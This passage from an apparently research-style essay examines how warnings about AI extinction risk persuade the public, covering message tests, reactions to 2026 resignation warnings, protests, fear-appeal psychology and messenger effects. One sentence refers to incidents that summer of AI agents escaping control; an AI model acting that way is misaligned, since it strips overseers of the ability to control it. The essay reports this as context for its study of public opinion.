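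This test shows which themes people prefer, which is useful to a campaign that can afford only one advertisement. It doesn't show that warnings of extinction fail. One theme had to come last even if all six would have moved people, and without a control group the researchers couldn't tell whether the extinction messages were better or worse than no message. The test also recorded only what respondents said would make them act, not whether they acted.

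The evidence for the psychological explanation is weaker than the evidence for the ranking. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. Klein and colleagues (2022) also repeated a classic terror management experiment in 21 laboratories with about 2,200 participants, and found that reminding people of death did not make them more defensive of their country. A simpler explanation for the low ranking is that people find extinction less likely than losing their jobs, as Hoes and Gilardi's participants did.

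Google searches give the argument some further support. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but stayed rare. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose alongside news of a teenager's suicide linked to a chatbot.

It is less clear whether fear of losing control of AI was falling at the time. Trippenbach and colleagues describe it as steady at around 60%, whereas the forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites Seismic Foundation polling as showing a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless they rest on different questions. The post agrees that extinction is a poor opening for most audiences, but mentions ControlAI as an exception. With a team of three, the campaign group used the danger of extinction to win over more than a hundred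 parliamentarians from several parties.

### The reaction of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation posts are a harder test of the argument, because they were about as blunt as a warning can be. People did not ignore them. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session, and Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

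Some people also related the warnings to their own lives. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother, Molly Kinder, who read the warnings on her phone after dropping her children off at elementary school and abruptly stopped walking a block away. Trippenbach and colleagues tested children and extinction as separate themes, but a parent who hears that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade may think first of a child who will still be at school then.

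Coxon's audience was more ready for such a message than the public had been in 2023. The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century, without mentioning AI. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the share who named AI or something similar as 7% in December 2022, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in late August 2026, shortly before Coxon resigned. The organisation calls its method rough, but with about 300 respondents, a rise of ten points in eight months is more than chance would normally produce. The organisation suspects that faster progress in AI and that summer's incidents of agents escaping control caused the rise. If so, Trippenbach and colleagues were right that concrete events move people, but these events also made extinction easier to imagine.

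Far fewer people joined street protests. About two dozen protested at a technology conference nine days after Coxon's posts (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). During a nationwide protest on 20 October, demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters to demand a freeze on rapid AI development and new rules from Congress (KQED, 2026, *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*). About 1,000 people joined a rally by the campaign group PauseAI on 21 November, and hundreds marched in London on 5 December (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*).

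A thousand people is far more than two dozen, but very few compared with the majority of Americans who tell pollsters they see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. This may be partly because there were few organisers. PauseAI had spent or raised only about $600,000 since it started in 2023.

It is also hard to tell which message drew the protesters. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the campaign page for the October protest, quotes Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction. But its partners included a nurses' union, climate groups and the Women's March, whose members had many other reasons to dislike AI companies. The London marchers wanted controls on AI and an end to the expansion of data centres. Trippenbach and colleagues had recommended a similar movement, but one that starts with everyday grievances, combines them and grows into a demand for general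 rules.

The warnings had less effect on the people who control the legislative timetable. Solender found no sign that Republican leaders in Congress considered the matter urgent, and the House had only four working days left before the November election. A senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said people who make extreme predictions usually damage their credibility.

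### Fear and the belief that something can be done

Psychologists have studied for decades why some frightening messages lead people to act and others lead them to stop listening. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an influential answer in 1992, mainly to explain health campaigns. In Witte's model, people who hear a warning first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If they think it trivial, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they consider whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. Those who believe both try to control the danger, while others try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them.

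If a cigarette packet shows only a picture of a diseased lung, a smoker who has already failed to quit several times may turn the packet over to avoid seeing it. Printing a telephone number for help with quitting beside the picture gives smokers something to do.

Many warnings about AI describe a danger but give people no way to act on it. The Center for AI Safety's statement compared the danger to nuclear war and named no measure that a reader could support. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press that he could do nothing to control AI, and Witte's model predicts that people in his position turn away from warnings. The model also suggests that some people suspect warnings are marketing because accusing the speaker relieves their fear. This is only one possible explanation, since people also have good reasons to distrust the companies.

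A warning that includes a proposed rule gives people something to support. Representative Ted Lieu's bipartisan bill, for example, would require developers to build a human-operated "kill switch" into AI systems, and a worried voter can write to a representative in favour of it. But the voter has to believe that the switch would work and that the letter would matter. Unlike a smoker, who can reduce their own risk by quitting whatever other smokers do, a voter cannot pass a law alone. A remedy can also reassure people without being effective. The safety researchers in Field's survey strongly rejected the idea that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

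Two Resistbot petitions to Congress fit the model, though they are very weak evidence for it. *Enact AI Regulations Now!!*, which cites Coxon's warning and asks for regulation in general terms, had 233 signatures. *Enact Meaningful AI Regulation Before It's Too Late*, which lists specific measures, including compulsory independent safety tests and a ban on AI improving itself without approval, had 1,394. The second may have had more signatures only because it was online for longer or had better publicity.

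*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna's master's dissertation at Oxford, reports the most relevant experiment. The 1,200 American participants read either nothing or one of three articles explaining how AI could lead to catastrophe. One article focused on the dangers, one on promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most. It increased the share who called existential risk from AI "extremely high" from 2% in the control group to 9%, and cut the share who called it "extremely low" to a third of the control group's level. But readers found it less credible than the hopeful one. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, partly because they were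 more confident that regulation would work, as Witte's model would predict. But the differences in support between the three articles were small enough to be due to chance.

The frightening article was the most effective at raising support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Its readers therefore did not respond to fear with denial, even though the article offered no solution. But the survey described the agency and the pause, so readers had already seen a remedy when they answered. To test the effect of a warning without a remedy, researchers would have to measure whether readers avoid the subject, and do so before suggesting any remedy.

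Johanna advises caution, having tested many things without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article for each tone, so other differences between the texts could have affected the results. However, larger studies of fear appeals, mostly about health, have had broadly similar results. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined experiments involving more than 27,000 people and found that frightening messages worked better when they told people what to do. The messages worked to some degree even without such advice, and the researchers found no circumstances in which the messages backfired.

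### Changing the messenger

In experiments that varied who gave a warning about AI, the source made surprisingly little difference. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans either a text about AI's effect on the environment or no text. The text described either how AI saves energy or how much energy it uses, and it came from either a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's environmental effect from −100 to 100.

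| Text | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The figures are changes relative to people who read nothing. What the text said mattered far more than who said it. Of the many opinions Brodeur and colleagues measured, the messenger affected only one, preference for a refrigerator with AI, and a single difference among so many could easily be chance. The negative texts also lowered expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, so a warning about electricity can make people gloomier about AI in general.

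These results probably don't extend to AI executives. The journalist in the experiment was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientific authority. Unlike Altman or Amodei, neither messenger had an obvious financial interest in the answer. Experiments on other subjects have found much larger effects when one source seemed trustworthy and the other did not.

Other studies changed the messenger and the message together. The most effective item in Georgiadis's tests was a CNN clip featuring the physicist Stephen Hawking, and one reader of Otto's post attributed its effect to Hawking's reputation. Another reader replied that an article mostly about Hawking had done no better than average, and that the clip was mostly an interview with the author James Barrat, who spoke well. Either reader could be right, since the clip and the article differed in almost every respect.

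The reading test in Field's survey hardly changed the experts' opinions. It came close to comparing the kinds of people who warn about AI today. Experts read a passage by Stuart Russell, a university professor, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, or Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, while a fourth group read a news article that did not mention existential risk. But Russell summarised the case for worrying about alignment, Joy wrote mainly about other technologies, and Aschenbrenner told a vivid story about the near future, so any difference between their readers could have come from what they wrote rather than who they were.

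None of these experiments attributed the same extinction warning to a company leader, an academic and a former employee in turn, so they can't show whether the public would have believed Coxon's posts less if Amodei had written them.
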